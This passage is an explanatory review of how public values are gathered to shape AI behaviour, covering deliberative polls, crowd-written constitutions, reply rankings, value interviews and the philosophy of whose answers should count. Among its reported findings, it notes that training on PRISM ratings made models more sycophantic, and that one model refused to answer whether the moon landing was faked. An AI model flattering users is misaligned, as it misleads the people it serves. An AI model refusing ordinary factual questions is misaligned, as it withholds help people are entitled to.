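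But people can converge and still move as Sunstein predicted, if the minority joins the majority. The American ratings from the 2023 forum roughly fit this pattern. Participants rated 35 proposals from 0 to 10, and for 27 of them the average moved further from the midpoint, on the side where it had started. In the control group, this happened for only 16. Most of these shifts were small, and good arguments for a popular proposal would produce the same pattern as social pressure. The data can't distinguish these explanations, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that balanced groups remove the problem.

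### Who takes part, and who asks

People selected at random for a deliberative poll can decline to take part. *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that even citizens' assemblies draw members by lot only from people who have opted in. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans, and 1,357 were interested in taking part. The lab invited 968 of them, and 393 completed the event, about one in ten of those interviewed.

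Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and describe them as generalisable to each country's population. But this weighting can't correct for participants' interest in AI, which seems to have been high. Before the forum, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Four months after the forum, Pew Research Center found that 23% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT.

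Running the discussions on an AI-assisted platform, as the 2025 forum did, may make the problem worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it. People with positive attitudes to AI were more willing than others to take part. A forum that recruits people for AI-assisted discussions could therefore lose some of the people whose objections are most important to hear.

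The control group partly solves this problem because its members had also said they were interested, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to come from enthusiasm alone. But in the United States, 40.6% of the people invited to the forum completed it, while 61.2% of the control group completed the second survey, so the groups may have ended up different even if they began alike. In Germany, the groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated. German participants began well below the control group on romantic use, at 3.77 against 4.83 on the 0–10 scale, and rose to 4.31. This rise explains the one gap that narrowed in the forum, but some of it may have occurred only because the first reading was unusually low.

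People may also drift back to their old opinions after they go home. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed the participants in America in One Room for about a year and found that they were more likely than the control group to vote in the 2020 election. The weekend therefore had a lasting effect on their behaviour, but this isn't evidence that their opinions on each proposal lasted. Opinions about AI from an old poll can also go out of date because the products have changed. For example, the Americans who discussed chatbots in 2023 had no reason to think about agents that can spend their money.

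The companies that pay for or cosponsor a forum have an interest in what it asks. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build them. In all three proposals on past conversations, chatbots would use those conversations "to offer the best user experience", wording that mentions a benefit to users but not the company's own reasons for wanting the data. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes a later forum that asked 550 people about the privacy of AI-powered wearable devices, which Meta sells.

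Sponsors can also influence how people hear about the results. For the 2024 forum, CDDRL emphasises that participants wanted transparency, consent and control. Meta reports this too, but presents the results as support for a vision of personalised AI and predicts that its products will be "deeply empowering".

The lab and Meta have responded to some of the criticism. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says that Meta will disclose more about how it uses the results and support independent researchers in analysing the data. Outside researchers can check whether the numbers are right and whether Meta acted on them, but they can't learn how participants would have answered questions that nobody asked, such as whether, after a weekend of learning about AI, they would want an employer to use it on their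 job application.

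## Collecting public values to shape how AI models behave

Companies that sponsor deliberative polls still have to decide what to do with the results. Other projects use people's answers directly, either to train a model or to check the rules its developer has written. Some ask for general principles, such as "be respectful", which is much like asking general questions about AI. Others ask people to judge particular replies, which is closer to asking about a specific use.

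Developers can train a model on either kind of answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. A model then uses the principles to choose the better reply in each pair, and the developer trains on those choices as well as on people's.

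### Voting on principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 US adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). On an online platform called Polis, people voted to agree, disagree or pass on statements about how the AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training could not achieve, such as a request that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

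To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. Any statement that passed must have had the support of at least 72% of each group. The resulting public constitution had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as a constitution Anthropic had already published.

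Researchers merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction for comparing two replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

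The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more willing to answer some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

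But the public's model matched Americans' political opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. People can hold strong opinions and not want a chatbot to share them, so a developer can't test whether a model follows the public's principles by checking whether it agrees with the public.

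The broad agreement on principles is weaker evidence of shared values than it looks. Prothro and Grigg's voters also agreed almost unanimously on abstract statements about democracy, but divided over particular cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies Converse's argument to constitutions. On this argument, most people will agree that an AI should be helpful or respect autonomy, but they may never have thought seriously about it. Support might also vary with wording, for example between "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which the paper treats as logically equivalent.

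Participants also voted on each statement separately, so their votes don't settle what a model should do when two principles conflict. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model and had no direct measure of how well it followed its constitution. More specific principles may help. According to *C3AI* (2025), Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles made a model relatively harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

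The Collective Intelligence Project has since developed a version of the process that any group can use. According to the project's *Community Models*, the original was tied to Anthropic's closed model, while the new framework is meant for models that anyone can download and modify.

### Ranking a model's replies

OpenAI already had a Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, when it consulted the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. They ranked four replies to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec.

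People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, random ordering would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% depends on more than public support for the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the requests, and an easier or harder set would have given a different figure, just as the list of uses in a poll affects the gap. The model that did the ranking had also learned from human preferences during its training, so its rankings may have matched people's partly for that reason, regardless of what the Model Spec says.

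OpenAI also tried to infer rules from people's rankings. In one version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that people would want a reply to take account of an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated version had missed this. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes but did not first ask participants whether the new rules matched what they had meant.

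Asking people about rules and models' replies together would help with this. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as the behaviour of its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest academic project of this kind. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first rated how important it was for an AI model to be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held conversations with 21 models in late 2023, on topics they chose themselves. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

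US participants preferred even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it next to three others. The models' ranking also depended on the topic. One open model, zephyr-7b, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If a company had collected ratings on only one kind of conversation, its favourite would have depended on which kind it chose, even if people's tastes stayed the same.

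Ratings can also reward behaviour that few people would vote for as a principle. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the same participants back two years later to try models trained on the PRISM ratings. Participants preferred these to the original model, but the training had also made the models wordier, more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more likely to behave as if they had a relationship with the user. Participants may have enjoyed this in a short conversation without wanting it over the long term. Training a model on one person's ratings was only slightly better than training it on everyone's, so pooling the ratings was not the main problem.

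### Interviewing people about hard cases

Someone who says they value honesty may mean that a chatbot should admit doubt, or that it should tell people hard truths. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to capture such differences by interviewing people about specific situations. They objected that public votes tend to favour vague principles that give a model little guidance, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities".

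The 500 participants resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three difficult messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A program built on GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should consider when replying. If someone answered with a slogan, the program asked about a choice they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to when making it. It summarised each person's answers as a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl reach her own decision, and another about helping her find more experienced people to talk to.

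To compare the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether each person had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. This produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows, with each arrow applying to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They found the leading values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values.

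Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair. One value, "informed autonomy", came from a woman who had considered an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though one example can't show that it usually does.

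GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote both the cards and the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants who agreed may have been responding to a persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results.

They also tested whether the values applied beyond their original situations. Participants were as likely to pick a card written about a different message (38.3%) as one written about their own (38.2%). This may mean that the values generalise well, or that the cards were not very specific.

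### Discussing cases in groups

People may also notice different things when they hear from others. For *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, who took part as women or as Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants. Each group discussed example chatbot conversations, chosen because they were neither clearly harmless nor clearly offensive.

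In one case, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that he was no longer "underprivileged" enough for a scholarship because he had worked for five years. A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted it could not tell and referred him to someone who could. The researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules, including one against making assumptions about users beyond what they have said.

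Ten of the rules were about impartiality. The published rules for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 had none, and those for DeepMind's Sparrow had one. The public's constitution for Anthropic had also emphasised impartiality. It came from a larger and broader sample and a very different procedure, so the emphasis is less likely to be an accident of either method.

The developers' rules focused much more on preventing harm. This category accounted for 73% of Llama 2's rules and 31% of Claude's, after allowing for rules that fitted several categories, but only 11% of the focus groups'. This may be partly because the researchers left the most offensive material out of the examples to protect participants, and people are unlikely to propose a rule against something they haven't seen.

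Large groups are hard to moderate, so some researchers have used AI to help people agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants write their opinions on a political or social question, and the system drafts statements that the group might accept, then revises them after participants criticise them. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those written by human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, but the researchers found no such change when people only read one another's opinions.

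A developer could use the Habermas Machine to write principles for a chatbot, though the machine does not itself change how a chatbot treats its users. Those principles might have the same weakness as other general principles, because people can accept a sentence and still disagree about what it requires. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well AI performs in mediation roles.

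The organisers of these projects usually decide what the public can influence. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to contribute to AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared unstated assumptions, and they encourage other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

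### One risky medical request

An invented example shows what a developer can learn from each kind of answer. Suppose 90 out of 100 people endorse the principle "respect the user's choices". They then read a message from a man asking a chatbot how to stop taking his antidepressant this week without seeing his doctor.

Reply A says that the chatbot can't help and that he should see his doctor. Reply B says that the decision is his, but warns that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and that doctors usually reduce the dose in stages. It also lists signs that he needs urgent help. Eighty people prefer reply B and 20 prefer reply A, for these reasons:

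| Preferred reply | Main reason | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| B | It is his decision | 35 |
| B | It warned him about withdrawal | 25 |
| B | It was clear and thorough | 20 |
| A | Only a doctor should advise on this | 12 |
| A | He may be too unwell to choose freely | 8 |

If the developer knows only that people endorse the principle, either reply could seem right, because the principle doesn't specify whether respecting a choice means helping with it. Reply B openly accepts the man's choice, but reply A also leaves him free to stop his medication.

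For this message, the ranking shows that most people prefer reply B. It also shows that at least 10 of the 90 people who endorsed the principle preferred reply A. They aren't necessarily inconsistent. Someone who thinks the man is too unwell to choose freely can believe in respecting people's choices and still want the chatbot to send him to a doctor.

But the ranking is a poor guide to what the chatbot should do next. Suppose the man replies that he understands the risks and wants a day-by-day schedule for reducing his dose. The 35 people who said it was his decision would probably want the chatbot to provide one. The 25 who liked the warning might not, and the 20 who liked the thoroughness could go either way. If everyone who preferred reply A is still opposed, between 35 and 80 people could support giving him a schedule, but a developer who had only the ranking might assume that all 80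 would.

An interview like those for the moral graph could narrow this down further. It might show that people care whether the man knows what withdrawal would feel like, or whether anyone close to him knows about his plan, and a chatbot could ask him about both.

Klingefjord and colleagues give a similar example with a real model. They wrote messages from a parent whose child did not want to take Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, and asked Claude 2.1 to select the most relevant principle from its constitution for each reply. Claude first chose a principle about not offering medical advice and suggested talking to the child's doctor. When the parent said they were overwhelmed, it switched to a principle about supporting life, liberty and personal security, and offered encouragement. Either principle could apply to the whole conversation, and the constitution did not specify which should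 take priority.

People also disagree about how to apply principles. For *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), raters read a list of principles and two replies, then said which reply followed the principles better or whether the two were similar. A rater gave the most common answer among the other raters 73.0% of the time on medical requests and 52.2% of the time on financial requests. The raters were told to consider only the principles, so their disagreement can't simply reflect different values. A developer who trains a model on a popular principle therefore still has to choose whose interpretation to use.

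### Do people's principles match their own judgments?

Collecting principles and rankings from the same people is the clearest way to find out whether training on one would produce a different model from training on the other. There is little evidence of this kind. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports a gap between principles and the choices in existing training data. But the people who made those choices had not necessarily endorsed the principles, so the gap could reflect disagreement between different people.

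PRISM is more useful because participants stated their priorities before they rated any replies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found only a weak correlation between these priorities and the reasons people later gave for preferring a reply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, then used 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 replies to test whether people who gave a quality a higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings.

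The answer depended on how they measured the quality. They first used simple features of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". On average across seven qualities, people's priorities made no detectable difference to how they rated replies with these features.

Chen and colleagues then used other participants' opinions to measure each model's strengths. People who gave a quality a higher priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched priorities with the wrong qualities. Stated priorities therefore had some influence on ratings, but it was small: a priority one standard deviation higher added about 0.9 points, on a 100-point scale, to what people gave a model for being strong on that quality. People gave 5.6 more points to a reply that was one standard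 deviation longer, though the survey had not asked about length.

Participants rated the importance of safe replies at 80.5 out of 100, but cautious phrases made almost no difference to how they rated replies, and refusals or reminders that the chatbot was an AI lowered their ratings. This apparent gap between principle and practice doesn't show that people cared less about safety than they claimed. Replies with more cautious phrases did not strike people as safer, and most replies seemed safe already, with an average score of 85.1 for the ones people preferred. People can value safety highly and still not choose between replies on that basis if all the replies seem safe.

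*Beyond Preferences* found a similar pattern in what people write. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) compared the principles PRISM participants wrote before talking to a model with the reasons other people gave for ranking one reply above another. The principles mentioned fairness, safety and tone more often, while the reasons focused more on whether a reply answered the question directly. The researchers point out that people rarely complain about dangers they don't encounter in ordinary conversations. The difference is a composition effect, because the principles cover rare and serious cases that the rankings mostly leave out.

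They therefore built a constitution from both sources. Survey respondents preferred it to one that a model had inferred from rankings alone, and considered it more morally grounded. The constitutions made little difference to the resulting models' performance on standard tests. Different people supplied the principles and the reasons, so the project can't show how often individuals contradict themselves.

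People's specific requests predicted their ratings better than their general priorities did, at least for length. In the PRISM data, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later rated long ones less favorably, as Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility would predict. General priorities showed no such link to ratings of long answers, even though longer answers tended to seem more factual.

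People's stated priorities and specific requests did little to help predict which replies they would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences put pairs of replies in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities changed that by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the method. Adding specific requests improved it by 0.13 points, while a better model of what people like in general improved it by 1.11. The LiteraryTaste study also found stated preferences of limited use. According to Chen and colleagues, it compared what 60 readers said they liked with their choices between 100 pairs of creative texts.

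These results may not apply to current chatbots. PRISM's models dated from 2023 and had instructions to keep their replies to 50 words or fewer, which left little room to show creativity or explain several points of view. The priorities were also broad qualities, such as being helpful, that rarely conflict in an ordinary conversation. They don't show whether people who support a user's right to choose would want a chatbot to help him stop his medication.

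*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests testing this by forcing people to make trade-offs. Researchers could ask people whether a chatbot should respect users' choices and whether it should protect users' health, and most would probably say yes to both. Researchers could then show the same people several requests like the one about the antidepressant, with different levels of risk, and find the level at which each person wants the chatbot to stop helping. That level might differ widely between two people who gave identical answers about the principles.

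## Which of a person's answers should count

Suppose a woman agrees in a survey that a chatbot should respect its users' choices. She then reads about a man who wants to stop taking his antidepressant this week, and says the chatbot should refuse to give him a schedule for stopping. More polling could confirm that she holds both views, but it couldn't determine which one a developer should follow. That depends on what the developer thinks people's answers are for, and there are at least four defensible positions on that question.

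### Following the principle

One position is that the general principle a person endorses should count. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges, who also have to apply general language to cases that nobody foresaw. He relates Constitutional AI to the legal philosophy of Ronald Dworkin, who wanted judges to decide hard cases by the principles that best justify the law as a whole.

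Some people would count the general answer, because anyone can read and criticise a principle in advance, and because principles protect people whom the majority dislikes. A principle also covers requests that no survey has asked about. On this view, the voters Prothro and Grigg surveyed were right to support free speech in general and wrong to make an exception for Communists.

But people can agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* distinguishes three possibilities when someone uses a list of principles to compare two replies: the relevant principles may all favour the same reply, they may conflict, or none may favour either. They conflict, for example, when one reply is "take an aspirin" and the other is "see a doctor", because a principle about being helpful favours the first and a principle about referring people to experts favours the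 second. Adding principles covers more requests but tends to create more conflicts, while making them more specific has the opposite effect.

When principles conflict or don't apply, whoever compares the model's replies has to decide which is better. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) reports that such cases are common in the data developers use for alignment, and that people sometimes disagree even when all the principles favour the same reply. A model can therefore learn principles that differ from the ones its developer publishes.

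A defender of principles can reply that the developer should also publish rules for resolving conflicts, such as "respect people's choices unless they may be too unwell to choose", which would make the disagreement visible. But it would be hard to write that rule without first thinking about someone like the man with the antidepressant. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whom Caputo quotes, thought that people who make rules for the future don't know all the facts and haven't fully decided what their own aims are.

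### Following the judgment about the case

The second position is to follow her judgment about the man. Caputo's example from law is Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy, in which judges compare a new case with ones courts already decided. People may agree that the chatbot should refuse this man even if they could never agree on why.

*Case Repositories* (2023) proposes a similar approach for AI, in which experts, members of the public and language models would help build a collection of judged cases to guide a model's behaviour. The collection is meant to complement a constitution.

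The main reason to count the specific answer is that it concerns the decision the chatbot has to make, so by the principle of compatibility it should be the better guide. The political theorist Alice Baderin gives another reason, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Philosophers' theories may already influence their judgments about cases, whereas the public's judgments are more independent and so provide a better check on a principle.

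Judgments about cases can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. In a 2015 study that the encyclopedia cites, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and framing of cases affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Judgments about some cases also don't settle new ones by themselves. If people would let a chatbot help someone cut down on coffee but not on antidepressants, they still have to decide whether a sleeping pill is more like coffee or an antidepressant.

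It is reasonable for people's answers to depend on some details. For example, people have good reason to judge a hiring system differently if a human reviews the applications it rejects. Researchers can randomise the order of the cases so that order effects roughly cancel out in the average. That helps a developer who needs an average, but it doesn't show what a particular person would have said if the cases had come in a different order.

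### Revising both

In the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person starts with considered judgments, made when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the result. They then look for principles that would explain those judgments. Where the two conflict, the person revises one or the other until the judgments and principles agree, so neither general nor specific answers always take priority.

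The woman might add an exception to her principle for people too unwell to choose. Or she might notice that she would let a friend make the same decision, and conclude that the chatbot should help after all.

Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method, which mostly tidies up a person's existing views, from a wide version, in which the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Ideally the person would consider every plausible principle, but Rawls doubted that anyone could. A survey could use only a modest version, such as showing people where their answers conflict and asking what they want to change.

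Critics object that two people can follow the method carefully and reach different views, and that the same person might reach a different view on another day. Rawls accepted that this could happen. The philosopher T.M. Scanlon recommends tracing where two people diverged and asking whether either now wants to change a step. If neither does, both views may be equally justified.

That is a reasonable answer for philosophers, who can leave a disagreement open. A chatbot has to either give the man a schedule or not, so its developer would still need a way to choose between the two views.

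*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the method to training in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a set of principles. It likens red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to checking whether an equilibrium holds up under pressure. The comparison is useful but omits an important part of Rawls's method, the person's reconsideration of her own views. A model can make its answers fit a constitution without the woman reconsidering anything, and those answers may be coherent but no closer to what she thinks.

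### Following what people would think

Fishkin's deliberative polls suggest a fourth position, which is to count the answer a person would give after hearing balanced arguments and discussing them with others. Most people have no time to study AI policy, so on this view their first answers show what they happen to have heard, and their later answers are a better guide to what they value.

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the political philosopher Lafont (2017) objects to giving participants in deliberative polls the power to make political decisions. Supporters describe these polls as both a mirror of the public and a filter that improves its opinions, but Lafont argues that they can't be both. A random sample mirrors the public when it arrives, but if the discussion changes its members' minds, their new opinions are no longer the public's. The question is then whether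 political decisions should follow the opinions the public actually holds or those it might have held after the same discussion.

Someone outside the sample also can't assume that they would have joined its majority, because the minority heard the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. After Meta's weekend forum in 2023, for example, 34% of the American participants still wanted chatbots to use past conversations without telling users.

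Defenders of deliberative polls can reply that an ordinary poll also leaves out most people, and that somebody has to decide in the meantime. Of the two samples, it seems better to follow the one whose members understood the question. Defenders can also publish the arguments that changed people's minds, so that nobody has to accept the result without seeing the reasons for it.

Lafont doesn't want to abolish these groups. If informed people reach a different view from the public, she thinks others should treat that as a reason to reopen the debate, not to close it. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a later set of replies to critics, she still prefers using the groups to encourage wider participation over giving them power.

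Her argument is about laws, which people have to obey, so it has less force against a company that uses a forum to set a chatbot's default tone, since users can change the setting or go elsewhere. The argument is stronger when the forum's conclusions determine how an AI system screens job applicants, who usually can't choose a different system without giving up on the job.

### Preferences that people construct as they answer

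All four positions become harder to apply if people construct a preference while answering a question. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets like this one. Each chip was worth 25 cents.

| Bet | If the player wins | If the player loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips | 1 chance in 12 of losing 24 chips | +9 chips |
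| Long shot | 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips | 10 chances in 12 of losing 5 chips | +9 chips |

Players chose between two bets, a likely win and a long shot. Later, they gave the lowest price they would accept to sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of the time they put a higher price on the long shot. Even among players who had chosen the likely win, 87% asked for more money for the long shot. Choosing seems to make people focus on the chance of winning, while setting a price seems to make them focus on the amount they could win.

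Economists repeated the experiment with larger stakes and other precautions, and the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent, none of which happens to survey respondents.

The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

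A developer may learn something different by asking people to choose between two replies than by asking them to score each reply out of 100. Asking about principles doesn't avoid the problem, since people might rank safety above freedom when they have to choose but rate the two equally when they don't. Reflective equilibrium may start from judgments that depend on how someone first asked the question. In a deliberative poll, the organisers help form the opinions they then measure.

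Slovic doesn't conclude that people's answers are worthless. He quotes a paper he wrote with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, in which they argue that researchers should act "not as archaeologists" but "as architects" who help people build a view they can defend. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), Payne, Bettman and Schkade propose a "building code" for this work, with guidelines for avoiding common faults.

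This way of thinking suits reflective equilibrium and deliberation best, because both are openly meant to change people's views. But it gives more responsibility to whoever runs the process. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who raised the same problem about doctors. A doctor who explains the options helps form the patient's preference, and has to do so without dominating them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists four signs that a preference is genuine: it stays the same over time, stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes. In one test, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

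Consistency isn't enough, however. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a test of consistency, but averaging their answers would combine answers to two different questions.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the basic target at all. Much of alignment research assumes that a person's choices reveal how much they value each option, apart from some random error. For two replies, A and B, the usual model is:

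probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B)))

U_A and U_B are the values the person places on the replies, and β is how reliably they choose the one they value more. If the values are equal, they choose each reply half the time.

A model that gives each bet a single value and adds random errors can't explain both results from the Las Vegas bets. Players chose the two bets about equally often, so in the model the bets had about the same value. Random errors should then have led players to price the long shot higher about half the time, but they did so 88% of the time.

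Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that a preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Two people can prefer the same reply to the man with the antidepressant for different reasons and then disagree about what the chatbot should do next.

People may also be unable to rank some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. They suggest modelling people as first judging the options by each of their values, then weighing those values against one another where they can, and then deciding.

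Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. They would still have systems learn from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. But negotiating a standard means asking people what they think, so someone still has to choose between asking about principles and asking about cases. People could agree that a good assistant respects choices and still disagree about the schedule.

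Several papers from 2026 extend the argument against relying on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* objects that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Constructive Alignment* adds that people form preferences partly by using AI, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* also rejects matching preferences, but proposes a non-negotiable minimum standard, even though it would rule out many things people want.

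*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* comes closest to offering a defence. It supports continuing to train on human feedback where one reply is clearly better, and points out that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use. This is a fair defence of using preferences to decide which summary is clearer, but it is less convincing for the antidepressant, where the disagreement is about which value should take priority.

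### Four tests for a measurement

The objections to these positions suggest four tests that a measurement of public values should pass, whichever position a developer takes.

1. It concerns the decision the developer is actually making. Support for "respecting choices" doesn't establish whether people want the chatbot to write the schedule.
2. It survives harmless rewording. If support changes when "reject" becomes "not accept", or when people score the options instead of choosing one, the developer has measured the question as well as the opinion.
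3. It represents the people the decision affects. For a hiring system, that includes applicants as well as the employers who buy it.
4. Other people can inspect the reasons behind it. Reasons help a developer extend an answer to new cases, and let people who weren't asked decide whether they agree.

A measurement can do well on one test by doing badly on another. In an invented example, a developer asks 50 recruiters and 50 job seekers whether AI may reject weak applications without human review. Everyone answers two equivalent versions of the question, and the developer counts only the people who give the same answer to both.

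| Group | People asked | Gave the same answer twice | In favour, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 50 | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Job seekers | 50 | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 32 (53%) |

The remaining answers stay the same when the question is reworded, and a small majority are in favour. But recruiters now outnumber job seekers by two to one, because they have thought more about the subject. If the developer weights the two groups equally again, support falls to 45%.

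The weighted figure is also flawed, because it uses the answers of 20 job seekers with firm opinions to represent 30 who may have no opinion or might come to a different one. The developer could give those 30 people information and time to discuss the question, which would probably make their answers steadier. But it would also make those people less like the other job seekers whose applications the system will reject.
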